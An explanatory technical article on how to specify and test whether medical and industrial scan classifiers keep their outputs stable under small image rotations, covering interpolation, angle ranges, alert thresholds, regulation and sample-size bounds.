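# Certifying that radiology and industrial inspection classifiers are robust to rotation before deployment

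## What it means for a scan classifier to be robust to rotation

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In a hospital, the picture might be a chest X-ray and the classes "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". In a factory, it might be a radiograph of a metal casting and the classes "cracked" and "intact". Most such classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights fitted to labelled examples during training. Training does not guarantee that the classifier will give the same answer when the picture is rotated by a few degrees, which happens when patients lie askew, parts slide crooked along a conveyor, or technicians mount detectors slightly off level.

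A classifier is robust to rotation if its output changes by no more than a stated tolerance for every rotation in a stated range. Nobody can check the claim unless both the tolerance and the range are given. The usual tolerance is that the predicted class does not change, except for labels that should change when the image turns. A stricter one might allow the predicted probability of disease to move by at most five percentage points. Rotation here means in-plane rotation, which turns the finished image about an axis perpendicular to it. Tilting the patient or part out of that plane makes the scanner record a different projection, which is a separate problem.

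### From pixels to class scores

A greyscale scan is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A neural network passes those numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and applies a nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses this standard description as the starting point for proofs about rotation.

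The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If $f_i(x)$ is the score of class $i$ for scan $x$, and $c$ is the correct class, then

$$m(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{i \neq c} f_i(x).$$

Suppose a classifier gives a scan scores of 2.1 for pneumonia, 1.4 for normal and 0.3 for a collapsed lung. If the patient has pneumonia, the margin is 0.7. If the lungs are healthy, the margin is −0.7 and the label is wrong. When the margin falls from 0.7 to 0.1 as the scan rotates, the label is still correct but the classifier is closer to an error. The same margin can mean different things in different networks, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes its margins ten times larger without changing any labels.

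If $g_x(\theta)$ is scan $x$ turned by angle $\theta$, the requirement for one correctly classified scan is that $m(g_x(\theta)) > 0$ for every $\theta$ in the range. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) states essentially this condition for networks intended for aircraft landing systems.

### What software does when it turns a picture

Moving each original pixel to its new place would leave holes in some spots and pile up several pixels in others. Software therefore works backwards. For each pixel $(i, j)$ of the output it computes the point $(u, v)$ in the original from which the value should come, a procedure called inverse mapping. With the centre of the picture at $(c_1, c_2)$, the formula is

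$$\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & \sin\theta \\ -\sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} i - c_1 \\ j - c_2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} c_1 \\ c_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The point $(u, v)$ almost never lands exactly on a pixel, so the software has to compute a value from the pixels around it. This is interpolation. The common bilinear version, which Cohen and colleagues also use, takes a weighted average in which nearer pixels count for more:

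$$I(u,v) = \sum_{k,l} p_{k,l}\,\max(0,\,1-|u-k|)\,\max(0,\,1-|v-l|),$$

where $p_{k,l}$ is the original value at pixel $(k,l)$. The sum runs over the whole picture, but every pixel one unit or more away in either direction has weight zero, which leaves at most four.

Rotating a scan digitally also blurs it slightly. If the picture turns by 4°, the output pixel at offset (10, 0) from the centre, measured in pixels, takes its value from offset (9.976, −0.698) in the original, because the cosine of 4° is 0.9976 and the sine is 0.0698. If the original pixel at (10, 0) has the value 0.2 and its neighbour at (10, −1) has the value 0.8, the new value is 0.302 × 0.2 + 0.698 × 0.8, or about 0.62, ignoring the inward drift of 0.024 pixel. The blur affects fine detail most. A bright crack one pixel wide, sampled halfway between pixels, comes out two pixels wide at half the contrast.

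Rotating an image by an angle $\theta$ moves a point at distance $r$ from the centre by $2r\sin(\theta/2)$, which for small angles is close to $r$ times the angle in radians. A 1° rotation moves a point at the edge of a 32-pixel-wide benchmark image, 16 pixels from the centre, by 0.28 pixel. In a radiograph 1,024 pixels wide, the same rotation moves a point at the edge, 512 pixels from the centre, by 8.9 pixels. Robustness to 1° covers much larger pixel movements in the radiograph, so success on the small image is weak evidence about the large one.

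Some pixels in the rotated picture have sampling points that fall outside the original picture. For a square picture rotated by 30°, this affects about 15% of the pixels. The values that software gives these pixels are called padding. *TSS* (2020) and *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022), which both develop guarantees for transformed images, pad with zeros, so these pixels are black. Another option is to mirror the picture at its border.

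In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found that accuracy dropped significantly when they trained with one kind of padding and evaluated with another. To check whether lost corners explained the errors on rotated photographs, they put each photograph on a larger black canvas before rotating it, so that nothing was cropped. Accuracy still collapsed at the worst angles.

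### Invariance, equivariance and the trouble with rotation

Invariance means that the output does not change when the input rotates. Equivariance means that internal features change in a known, predictable way. *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection* (2025) gives the usual definition: a network $\Phi$ is equivariant to a transformation $T$ if

$$\Phi(Tx) = T'\,\Phi(x)$$

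for some transformation $T'$ of the features. When $T'$ leaves everything alone, the network is invariant. A map of the edges in a scan should be equivariant, since the edges turn with the scan, while a diagnosis of pneumonia should be invariant.

Convolutional neural networks, a standard design for image classification, come close to this ideal for shifts. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results. These sums form a feature map. Since the kernel is the same everywhere, shifting a scan three pixels to the right shifts the map by the same amount. Averaging the map over all positions gives a number that the shift does not affect.

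That argument holds only for an endless picture and a layer that computes a value at every position. Real pictures have borders, and real networks skip positions to save computation, which is known as stride. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, give the example of a feature that responds only when a small pattern sits exactly under the kernel's centre. With a stride of two, the feature responds if the pattern lies on an even pixel but not if it lies on an odd one. In one network the strides multiply to 60, so exact shift behaviour holds for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. In their tests on everyday photographs, a one-pixel shift changed the top prediction up to 30% of the time. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, report that a one-pixel shift still significantly changes the internal representation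 for about 40% of test images in newer models such as DINO-v2.

Rotation is a worse problem than shifts because nothing in the design even approximates the property. A kernel that responds to vertical edges responds weakly to the same edges when they are horizontal. Turning the input has the same effect as turning the kernel the opposite way and then turning the resulting map, so the old feature map does not determine the new one. *HexaConv* (2018) states that convolution is not rotation equivariant. The exception is a kernel whose weights depend only on distance from its centre and so stay the same when it is turned. The problems with shifts also apply to rotation, because far from the centre a small turn is locally close to a shift, by an amount that varies across the picture.

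In *SRE-Conv*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary 18-layer convolutional network on small medical images, without adding rotated copies of the images, and tested it on scans rotated in steps of 10°. Accuracy fell from 93.3% to 77.4% on pneumonia X-rays, from 76.4% to 33.5% on optical cross-sections of the retina, and from 93.3% to 46.6% on CT images of abdominal organs. On blood cells it fell only from 95.8% to 92.9%, probably because cells already appear at every angle in the training images. The test included rotations much larger than a slightly crooked patient would cause, and many developers train on rotated copies, so the figures show the limits of the basic design more than how a finished product would perform.

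Quarter turns are a special case because they need no interpolation or padding on a square picture. At 90° the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so the formula sends offset $(a, b)$ to $(b, -a)$. Every sampling point then coincides with a pixel, and software only moves pixels around. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) uses this property. Shifts and quarter turns together form a closed set, meaning that any sequence of these moves equals a single move in the set, and a network can be exactly equivariant to all of them.

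An ordinary network's output can change when an image is rotated by a quarter turn, even though the rotation loses no image information. Training on rotated copies does not reliably fix this. In *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026), adding quarter-turned copies to the training data of a standard convolutional network lowered accuracy by an average of 7.71 points across nine datasets.

*Empirical Evaluation of Invariances in Deep Vision Models* (Keremis, Vrochidou and Papakostas, 2025) tested ten image recognition models on everyday photographs rotated in steps. Some models were convolutional and others were transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. All ten lost accuracy at angles between quarter turns, such as 30° and 60°, and partly recovered at 90° and 180°. The model that was most accurate on upright photographs fell from 84% to between 70%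 and 77% at the in-between angles, and another fell from 78% to below 50% at many of them. Interpolation and padding may explain part of this pattern, but the experiment does not separate their effects from the effect of orientation. Whatever the cause, testing a classifier at 90° does not show how it will perform at 4°.

### Consistent is not the same as correct

A classifier that labels every casting "intact" is consistent under rotation, because its label never changes, but it misses every defect. *ML4ML* (2021) defines invariance by consistency alone, and notes that other researchers count a prediction only when it is also correct, a measure they call robust accuracy. The difference matters for the chest X-ray task in Du and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy barely moved under rotation, from 94.5% to 94.3%. The task covers many findings at once, most of them absent in most patients,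 so a network that mostly answers "absent" would score much the same at any angle.

Comparing overall accuracy before and after a rotation has a different weakness, because it can hide changes to individual labels. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) lists this comparison as one measure of invariance. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 scans right, and a 5° turn makes 40 of the right answers wrong and 40 of the wrong ones right. Accuracy is still 90%, but 80 scans have changed label, so in a hospital 80 patients' results would depend on how they lay.

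Averaging over angles also hides failures. Suppose each scan fails at exactly one of 31 tested angles, and that angle varies from scan to scan. Average accuracy is then 96.8%, but accuracy at each scan's worst angle is zero. Engstrom and colleagues measured both quantities for rotations of up to 30° in either direction. They used a random angle for average accuracy and a grid of 31 angles for worst-case accuracy, counting an image as a failure if it was mislabeled at any angle on the grid.

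| Images | Unrotated | Random angle | Worst of 31 angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.3% | 95.7% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 92.6% | 75.4% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 76.0% | 67.9% | 45.0% |

Training with random rotations and shifts raised worst-angle accuracy to 76.3% on CIFAR10, but only to 47.3% on ImageNet. The angles that produced errors were scattered across the range, with correct answers between them, so correct answers at −5° and +5° do not guarantee one at 2°. These results come from benchmark images and 2017 networks, and the percentages will not carry over to a modern radiology system. The gap between average and worst-angle accuracy still matters, because a requirement that covers every rotation in a range must hold at the worst one.

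### Tests, proofs and internal features

Testing means rotating real scans to a chosen set of angles, running the classifier on each copy and comparing the outputs. This works for any classifier, and a single changed label shows that the classifier fails the requirement. If no label changes, the result applies only to the scans and angles tested.

A proof covers every angle in a continuous range for one scan. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, bounds the values each pixel can take as the angle varies, carries those bounds through the classifier's layers, and checks that the resulting lower bound on the margin is above zero. Batten and colleagues point out that a negative bound does not settle whether the classifier is robust, since the classifier may misclassify the scan at some angle or the bounds may be too loose.

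Another way to study robustness is to compare a network's internal features before and after a scan is turned. Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025) did this for chest X-rays turned by 15° and 30° in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*. Classifiers caught a markedly smaller share of the diseased cases among the quarter of images whose features changed most, even though their average confidence was highest on those images. A large change can be used to flag a scan for a radiologist, but the size of the change does not establish whether the label changes when the scan is turned.

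## Deciding which rotations count and what must stay the same

The range of angles to test and how much performance loss to allow depend on where the classifier will be used and what people will do with its output. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, quote a broad definition from the ISO/IEC technical report TR 24029-1, under which a robust system maintains its performance "under any circumstances". They consider this unfeasible to validate and prefer to define robustness relative to a specified set of possible input changes and a permitted loss of performance. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, call the first "robustness to what" and the second "robustness of what".

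For a chest X-ray classifier, the requirement might be that for every upright frontal X-ray it classifies correctly, the decision whether to alert a radiologist stays the same under any rotation from −10° to +10°. The developer must be able to justify each part of this requirement, starting with the 10° limit.

### Finding the angle range

A developer can look for the range of angles to certify in the archive of the hospital or factory that will use the classifier, but "rotation" in hospital quality records usually means that the patient was turned relative to the detector, not that the picture was turned. A range taken from those records would describe the wrong angle. *CXReasonAgent* (2026), which describes an automated reader of chest X-rays, assesses rotation by comparing the distances from the inner ends of the two collarbones to the midline of the spine. These distances become unequal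 when the patient turns one shoulder towards the detector, which is an out-of-plane rotation, but stay equal when the finished picture is turned. In *An AI-based algorithm for the automatic evaluation of image quality*, a study of chest X-rays of dogs, "rotated" likewise means that the animal did not lie parallel or perpendicular to the detector.

The collarbones can still supply the correct tilt angle. Suppose both rise at 15° from the horizontal when the picture is straight. Turning the picture by 3° makes one rise at 18° and the other at 12°, so the tilt is half the difference between the two angles. *Application of multi-scale feature extraction and explainable machine learning* describes software that measures this difference to judge how well technicians positioned the patient. To check the software, two radiologists each measured 226 images three times by hand. A raised shoulder produces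 the same difference as a tilted picture, so it helps to also measure the angle between the spine and the picture's vertical edge.

In CT, a patient who rolls slightly to one side appears turned in the image, because an axial slice cuts across the body. *Measurement of vertebral rotation in adolescent idiopathic scoliosis with low-dose CT* reports an average pelvic tilt of 2.4° in patients lying face down, with a standard deviation of 2°, a median of 2° and a range of 0.7° to 8.2°. The researchers used this tilt to correct angles on axial slices, so it should correspond to a turn within the slice. Setting the limit at the mean plus two standard deviations, a common shortcut, would give 6.4° and exclude the most tilted patient. These patients had marked spinal curvature, so their figures are weak evidence of how far people turn when standing for a chest X-ray.

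Expert judgement can suggest an upper limit where measurements are missing. According to *Bi-planar calibration method for templating of hip joint arthroplasty*, a patient is unlikely to be more than 30° off in a side-view hip X-ray because staff would notice while positioning the patient. However, that limit applies to how far the body turns, not how far the picture tilts. Equipment logs also need to be checked for which angle they record. For example, the portable X-ray unit in *Development of Portable Digital Radiography System* monitors the angle between the X-ray source and the detector, which affects the projection.

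In a factory, the fixture often limits the angle. A part of length $L$ in a channel with total clearance $c$ can turn by roughly $c/L$ radians before it touches the sides. With 4 mm of clearance, a part 200 mm long can turn by about 1.1° either way. The range should also allow for wear in the fixture and for a detector mounted slightly off level. A part dropped loose on a conveyor may arrive at any angle, so the range is the full circle.

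Archived scans are already tilted, so the rotations needed to test them differ from the body tilts in the requirement. If the requirement covers body tilts from −10° to +10° and a scan is already tilted by +4°, software has to rotate it by −14° to +6°. Rotating every stored scan by ±10° would test this one from −6° to +14°, which misses the required tilts below −6° and adds tilts above +10° that the requirement doesn't cover. The requirement therefore has to specify whether angles are relative to the upright body or to the stored image.

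### Pictures stored sideways

Imprecise patient positioning produces angles spread around zero, while a wrong setting or missing metadata typically rotates the image by a quarter or half turn. Widening the certified range from 10° to 180° to cover a few turned images would require the developer to guarantee the classifier's behavior at angles such as 50°, which hardly ever occur. It is simpler to catch the turned images before they reach the classifier.

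One option is to reject rotated images. *A free web service for fast COVID-19 classification of chest X-Ray images* (2020) describes a filter trained to reject chest X-rays rotated by 90°, 180° or 270°, along with X-rays of other body parts and everyday photographs. Another option is to correct the rotation. In *A Tool for Automatic Estimation of Patient Position in Spinal CT Data*, Jakubicek, Vicar and Chmelik (2020) trained a network to predict how far a scan had turned and restore the standard position, because many research datasets don't record the patient's position. Its accuracy was 99.55%, or about one error in 222 scans. Since an error can turn an upright scan on its side, anyone who installs such a tool should test it together with the classifier.

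*Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of an orientation checker cited here. The network sorts chest X-rays into upright, inverted, turned left and turned right. On 87,510 X-rays from a hospital that supplied no training data, the paper's results table gives an accuracy above 99.9% (fewer than 90 errors), but its discussion gives 99.3% (about 600 errors).

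Even at the lower figure, most flags could be false in a working hospital, where nearly every image is upright. The researchers instead assigned the four orientations at random in equal shares. Suppose 100 of 100,000 X-rays are sideways, and the checker catches all 100 but also flags 0.7% of the upright ones. About seven in eight of its roughly 800 flags would then be false. A technician can clear each false flag at a glance, whereas automatic rejection would hold up about 700 good scans.

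Angles between 10° and 90° also need a rule. The obvious one is to send those scans to a person, provided the system can detect them.

### Choosing the output condition

The simplest condition is that the predicted class stays the same. However, many medical classifiers give each finding a score between 0 and 1, and the hospital sets a threshold above which the software raises an alert. If the threshold is 0.5, a scan whose score rises from 0.48 to 0.52 when rotated goes from no alert to an alert, while a scan whose score rises from 0.80 to 0.95 triggers an alert both times. If staff act only on the alert, a rule that scores may move by at most 0.05 would give the wrong result for both scans, passing the first and failing the second.

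For such a product the condition should refer to the threshold. If $s(x)$ is the score of scan $x$, $t$ is the threshold and $g_x(\theta)$ is the scan turned by $\theta$, the requirement is

$$\big(s(g_x(\theta)) - t\big)\,\big(s(x) - t\big) > 0$$

for every $\theta$ in the range. The product is positive only when both scores lie on the same side of the threshold.

A tolerance on the score is still useful. If the software also sorts the radiologist's worklist by score, a rise from 0.80 to 0.95 may move one patient ahead of many others. If the hospital later raises its threshold to 0.9, the same rise changes the decision. A developer who lets customers choose the threshold should therefore also limit how much the score can change.

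Some products send uncertain cases to a person, for instance all scores from 0.45 to 0.55. A rotation that moves a score from 0.48 to 0.52 then doesn't change how the case is handled, but one that moves it from 0.54 to 0.56 does. These products have two thresholds instead of one, though crossing either usually does less harm than going straight from "no alert" to "alert".

Like overall accuracy, AUROC can stay the same when a rotation changes individual decisions. AUROC, a common measure in medicine, is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased scan scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. If a rotation lowers every score by 0.1, the scans stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. But if the alert threshold is 0.5, patients who scored between 0.5 and 0.6 are no longer flagged.

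### When the answer should change

Some classifiers should change their output when the image rotates. When an upright chest X-ray is rotated by 90°, Mitsuyama and colleagues' network should change its label from "upright" to "left rotation" or "right rotation". At 4° the label should still be "upright". At 45° none of the network's four labels is correct, so the requirement should exclude angles around 45°. The network also classifies whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back, back to front or side to side. Rotating the image does not change the beam's path through the patient, so this output should stay the same at every angle.

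Findings on one side of the body, such as a collapsed left lung, need more care because a half turn is easily confused with a mirror flip. Measured from the centre of the picture, a half turn sends the point $(a, b)$ to $(-a, -b)$, and a left-right flip sends it to $(-a, b)$. Both move the heart to the other side of the picture, but the half turn also leaves the body upside down, and a second half turn restores it. A left-right flip leaves the body upright with its heart on the wrong side, which looks like situs inversus, a rare condition in which the organs lie on the opposite side from usual. No rotation undoes a flip. A top-to-bottom flip also swaps the body's left and right, since it equals a half turn followed by a left-right flip.

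Developers often add rotated and flipped copies to their training images. The CT images in Balli and colleagues' experiment included both, which did no harm because they showed cylinders in a plastic block, with no left or right to confuse. Adding flipped copies of chest X-rays could train a classifier to ignore which side the heart is on.

Confusing left and right on an X-ray can be fatal. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* reports that a premature baby died after doctors opened the wrong side of the chest because the X-ray had no left-right marker. It also cites a study that found correctly placed markers on only 32% of X-rays. For brain scans, *A Neural Network Approach to Identify Left–Right Orientation of Anatomical Brain MRI* describes left-right flips as very unlikely in DICOM, the usual hospital format, but a persistent problem in NIfTI, another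 common format for medical images. NIfTI archives therefore need to be checked for flips before they are used to test rotation.

The requirement also has to define whether "left" and "right" in each output refer to the patient or the picture. "Collapsed left lung" refers to the patient's left and should stay the same however the picture is rotated, but "abnormality in the right half of the picture" should change after a half turn.

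A rotation can also remove the evidence for the correct answer. In an X-ray 1,024 pixels wide and high, a side marker centred 26 pixels from the two nearest edges leaves the frame after a turn of a little over 3° in either direction, well inside a range of 10°. For a classifier that reads the marker, the correct answer then changes from "left" to "cannot tell". *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs* describes classifiers that identify images with missing or insufficient markers. The same problem arises when a turn cuts off a lower corner of a lung, where small amounts of fluid collect. The larger canvas that Engstrom and colleagues used avoids both problems if the classifier can accept the larger image.

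In manufacturing, a buyer may accept scratches along the direction in which a metal sheet was rolled but reject scratches across it. If the picture shows the edges of the sheet, the classifier can in principle work out the rolling direction at any angle, so its label should stay the same when the picture is rotated. If the picture shows only a close-up of bare surface, a quarter turn makes an acceptable scratch look exactly like an unacceptable one. Training cannot fix this, so the factory has to control the angle or supply it to the classifier as an extra input.

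### Setting limits by harm

The requirement should set a separate limit for each kind of error, because a single limit on the label change rate treats all changes alike. Suppose a hospital tests 10,000 chest X-rays, 500 of which show a collapsed lung, and rotation changes 1% of all labels. If all 100 changes are collapsed lungs that the classifier stops reporting, rotation has made it miss 20% of the collapsed lungs. If all 100 are false alarms for healthy patients, about 1% of healthy patients have to wait for a second look.

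Tamponi and colleagues make the same point with examples from outside medicine. A video filter for children should hide some harmless videos to avoid showing a harmful one, while a shop may tolerate false alerts to catch most thieves. They also argue that riskier uses, such as clinical decisions, need lower tolerances.

Suppose the hospital's safety team judges one missed collapsed lung to be roughly as bad as 50 false alarms. With a 1% limit on each error, the classifier could miss 5 of the 500 diseased patients and raise 95 false alarms among the 9,500 healthy ones. The 5 misses would be as bad as 250 false alarms, so they would account for most of the harm despite being 19 times rarer. Lowering the limit on misses to 0.2%, or one patient in 500, would reduce their harm to that of 50 false alarms, but verifying that the classifier meets this limit takes many scans of diseased patients.

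The weights are judgements, and people will disagree about them. Some errors should stay out of the weighted sum. Fewer false alarms should not offset a report that names the wrong lung, and a factory would not accept a missed crack in a brake part in exchange for rejecting fewer castings. The team can set a separate fixed limit for each of these errors and require someone to investigate every case that appears in testing.

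### What laws and standards ask for

The EU's AI Act does not specify a range of rotation angles. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Tamponi and colleagues point out that it sets no metrics or acceptability thresholds. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

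The Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards. Following them is voluntary, but a developer who does so gains a legal presumption of compliance. Tamponi and colleagues describe the main robustness series, ISO/IEC 24029, as it stood in 2025. Part 1 is an overview of statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess neural networks. Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof, but it had not yet become a European standard. A planned Part 3 would cover deliberate attacks and differences between training data and real use. Tamponi and colleagues doubted that any of the three parts would be specific enough for a developer to know which changes to test and what threshold to apply.

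An inspection system may also come under the EU's Machinery Regulation if it acts as a safety component, meaning its failure could endanger people. A classifier that stops a press when it detects a cracked tool might qualify, while one that only sorts finished castings by quality normally would not. The regulation sets general safety requirements but gives no figure for image rotation.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some AI health software as medical devices (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). The agency published draft guidance on such software in January 2025 and had not finalised it by the start of October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. It was on the lower-priority list in FDA's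 agenda for the previous year. According to FDA's summary, the draft recommends what to include in an application to market a device and how to manage the device over its lifetime. Manufacturers still have to choose an angle range and justify it.

MedTech Dive reported from a 2026 talk by the head of the agency's device centre that developers must train their algorithms on data that reflects the intended patients. If a product will read bedside X-rays from intensive care, it makes sense to measure tilt in those images too, not only in images of patients who can stand.

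Tamponi and colleagues support their case for more specific standards by comparing two studies of medical image classifiers. The first study tested a classifier for detecting kidney cancer in images of stained tissue against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The second used a classifier for detecting signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on other images from that hospital and on an American collection. The first study compared AUROC with and without the attacks and counted how often they succeeded, while the second compared AUROC on the Shenzhen and American images.

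The comparison shows that researchers made different choices, but not that the two uses require different tests. An attacker could alter a chest X-ray too, and tissue images also vary between laboratories. The two uses do differ in rotation, because tissue can lie on a glass slide at any angle. A classifier for slides should therefore cover the full circle, while one for chest X-rays should cover a few degrees either side of upright and have a separate check for images stored sideways.

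## Testing with rotated images

The code for a rotation test is short. Most mistakes come from rotating the scan at the wrong stage of processing, or from counting rotated copies of one scan as separate patients.

### Running the test

The developer starts by freezing every step between the scanner and the output, including the resizing, brightness adjustment, network weights and alert threshold. The threshold can matter as much as the weights. In *Machine learning vs. radiomics for discriminating atypical cartilaginous tumors from benign enchondromas*, Joham, Woltsche and colleagues (2026) raised the share of atypical tumours that one classifier caught from 57% to 87% by choosing a different threshold. If the developer adjusts the threshold after seeing the rotation results, those results no longer apply to the product. The developer should also test on scans that nobody used for training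 or for setting the threshold.

Next the developer sets the test angles, which should cover the required range of body tilts and include 0°. The developer then rotates each scan at the point where a real tilt would enter the pipeline, normally at full resolution before any cropping or resizing. Rotating after shrinking blurs the network's input more. If the software shrinks a radiograph from 1,024 to 256 pixels wide, interpolation at full resolution smears detail over about one original pixel, or a quarter of a pixel after shrinking, while rotating the small version smears detail over a whole pixel of the input. The order also matters when the software squeezes a rectangular image into a square, because rotating the squeezed image by 10° does not reproduce the image of a patient lying at a 10° tilt.

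For every copy, the developer records the patient or part, the angle, the predicted label and all the class scores. The scores show how close a scan came to changing label, and the developer can use them to recompute the results if a customer later wants a different threshold. Finally, the developer groups the copies by patient or part, so that each patient or part counts once.

### Choosing the angles

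The simplest test uses a fixed grid of angles. For example, half-degree steps from −10° to +10° give 41 angles. Anyone can repeat the test, and a plot of accuracy against angle shows where accuracy begins to fall. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) evaluates each angle separately. Besides accuracy, it reports averages that give every class equal weight, because accuracy can stay high while a classifier fails on a rare class. Its experiments leave rotated copies out of training to isolate the effect of the network's design. A developer preparing a release should instead test the network exactly as trained.

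The grid of test angles has to cover both directions. The heart sits to one side of the chest, so rotating an X-ray by +10° and by −10° are different tests. Keremis and colleagues stopped at 180° on the grounds that results beyond it mirror those below, which is reasonable for everyday photographs because most objects in them can face either way.

A second design searches for the worst angle of each scan. The search can start with the grid, then test more finely around the angles with the smallest margins. Testing every 0.05° within half a degree of one grid angle takes 18 extra copies. Jérémie, Daucé and Perrinet (2026), in *Foveated Retinotopy Improves Classification and Localization in Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead picked the angle with the highest loss and checked the label there. Loss rises as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. With more than two classes,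 this method can miss errors. Suppose the correct class gets a probability of 0.40 at 3°, with three rivals at 0.20 each, and 0.45 at 7°, with one rival at 0.55. The loss is higher at 3°, where the label is right, so the search misses the error at 7°. Searching for the smallest margin avoids this problem.

Searching for failures by following the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is quicker than trying many values but less thorough. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) compared both methods on brightness changes in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* and found up to 64.8 times as many failures by trying every value. Rotation has only one parameter, the angle, so testing a dense grid of angles is usually practical.

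The third design draws angles at random from the tilts expected in use, for instance those measured in the hospital's archive. It estimates how often rotation will cause an error in practice, which neither a grid nor a search can do, but it can miss rare tilts. If tilts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3°, only 0.27% exceed 9° in either direction, and a sample of 300 random angles has a 44% chance of containing none of them. Testing a requirement that covers every angle up to 10° therefore takes a grid or a search, with random sampling as a supplement.

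### Three measures

Let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the predicted class of scan $x$, $c$ the correct class, $g_x(\theta)$ the scan rotated by $\theta$, and $\Theta$ the set of tested angles, including 0°. The label change rate is the share of scans for which $\hat{y}(g_x(\theta)) \neq \hat{y}(x)$ at one or more angles in $\Theta$. Worst-angle accuracy is the share of scans for which $\hat{y}(g_x(\theta)) = c$ at every angle in $\Theta$. Adding angles to $\Theta$ can raise the label change rate or lower worst-angle accuracy but can never do the reverse, so results for two products are comparable only if their developers used the same angles.

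Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a random change leaves the classifier with the right answer. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define it for small random changes to an image's pixels. The version for rotation is

$$R(x) = \Pr_{\theta \sim D}\big[\hat{y}(g_x(\theta)) = c\big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of angles expected in use. Their text describes the quantity as the probability that the prediction stays unchanged, but their formula compares the prediction with the correct label. The two differ for a scan that the classifier gets wrong at every angle, which scores zero under the formula although its label never changes.

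The three measures can give very different impressions of the same classifier. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 upright scans correctly. Rotation makes it mislabel 60 of those 900, each at a tenth of the likely tilts. Of the 100 scans it mislabels upright, 30 switch to another wrong class at some angle. The label change rate is 9%, worst-angle accuracy is 84%, and average probabilistic robustness is 89.4%, compared with an upright accuracy of 90%. A buyer who saw only the average probabilistic robustness would conclude that rotation hardly matters, even though the label for 9% of the scans depends on how the patient lay.

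### How many patients

If a share $p$ of all patients would change label somewhere on the grid, the chance of seeing no changes among $n$ independent patients is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If no labels change in a test of 300 patients, the result supports the claim that fewer than about 1% (0.99%) of such patients would get a different label at the tested angles. If one patient's label changes, this upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

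Testing each patient at 41 angles produces 12,300 images. The 41 copies of one scan are not independent, so putting 12,300 into the formula would give an incorrect bound of 0.024%. The classifier will probably pass at every angle for a patient with obvious pneumonia, and may fail at many angles for a patient whose score is close to the threshold. The extra angles make the test of each patient stricter but add no information about patients outside the sample.

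Several scans of the same patient raise the same problem. The chest X-ray test set that Shu and colleagues used holds 42,918 images from 10,081 patients, an average of more than four each. The safe approach is to use one scan per patient, or to count a patient as a failure if any of their scans fails. In a factory, 300 castings from one mould may share a flaw or a surface texture, so the sample should include castings from several moulds, shifts and machines.

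Stricter limits on misses require larger test samples. To show at 95% confidence that rotation causes a miss in at most 0.2% of patients with a collapsed lung, a developer needs to test 1,497 such patients without a single miss. Allowing for one miss raises the number to about 2,370. If 5% of patients have the condition, finding 1,497 of them means searching about 30,000 patients' scans. The scans can come from an archive, but a hospital that picks only obvious cases will get too favourable a result, since faint cases lie closest to the classifier's threshold.

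An error bound from random sampling covers other patients only if the test samples patients as well as angles. If a classifier makes no errors on scans from 300 patients, each rotated by one random angle, the test bounds its average error rate over patients and tilts at about 1%. If it makes no errors on a single scan rotated by 300 random angles, the test shows only that the classifier gets that scan wrong at fewer than about 1% of likely tilts.

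### Failures that the software causes

Rotating a scan digitally also blurs it, fills its corners with padding and cuts off whatever leaves the frame. If the classifier's predicted label changes, any of these effects may be the cause.

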